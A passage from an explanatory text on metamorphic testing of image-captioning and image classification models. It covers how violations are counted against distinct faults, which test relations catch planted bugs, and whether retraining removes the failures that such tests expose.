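Xie and colleagues reduce such repetition by counting distinct objects. When they stretched photographs to test VinVL, ReIC reported 541 violations, which involved only 365 distinct objects in 169 photographs. This count is fairer, but it can still exceed the number of faults. If a system misses a dog in each of 50 photographs because its training data contained few small dogs, the count is 50 even though all the misses have the same cause.

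With planted bugs, the tester knows how many faults there are and can see which relation catches each one. When Rehman and Izurieta compared labels with a chi-square test in one of their programs, mirroring and the small rectangle each caught four of the seven bugs, but not the same four. Mirroring and scattered dots together caught all six that any relation could catch. A tester can therefore save time by choosing relations that catch different bugs, even if another relation catches more on its own.

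Nobody has a list of the faults in a real trained model. In practice, a tester could count a group of failures as one fault if a single repair removes them all. For a coding bug, the repair is a corrected line. For each of the 151 wrong human captions that MetaIC exposed in COCO's training data, it is a corrected caption. For a weakness in the learned parameters, it is usually more training, and the tester has to run the model again to see which failures are gone.

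### Does retraining remove the violations?

The evidence for captioning systems is indirect. When Yu and colleagues trained the base version of Oscar on MetaIC's failures, its scores rose on all four standard caption-quality measures they checked, including CIDEr. Its score on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in human captions, rose from 22.8 to 24.8. But they don't report running MetaIC on the retrained model, so it isn't known how many violations disappeared.

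The evidence for rotations and shifts is more direct, because Engstrom and colleagues tested their retrained classifiers on the same kinds of changes. Retraining removed most of the worst-case failures on handwritten digits but helped less on ImageNet. Even after training on the worst of ten random changes, the ImageNet classifier still failed on nearly half of the images for at least one combination of rotation and shift.

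A convincing experiment would set aside some of the source photographs before retraining, because the model could otherwise memorise the corrected images. The experiment would also train a second copy of the model for just as long on ordinary photographs, since extra training alone may improve the scores. The tester would then run the metamorphic test on both models with photographs that neither had seen, and have people check a sample of the pairs that passed as well as those that failed. If nobody checked the passing pairs, a model that had learned to make the same mistake on both images in a pair would appear to have been repaired.
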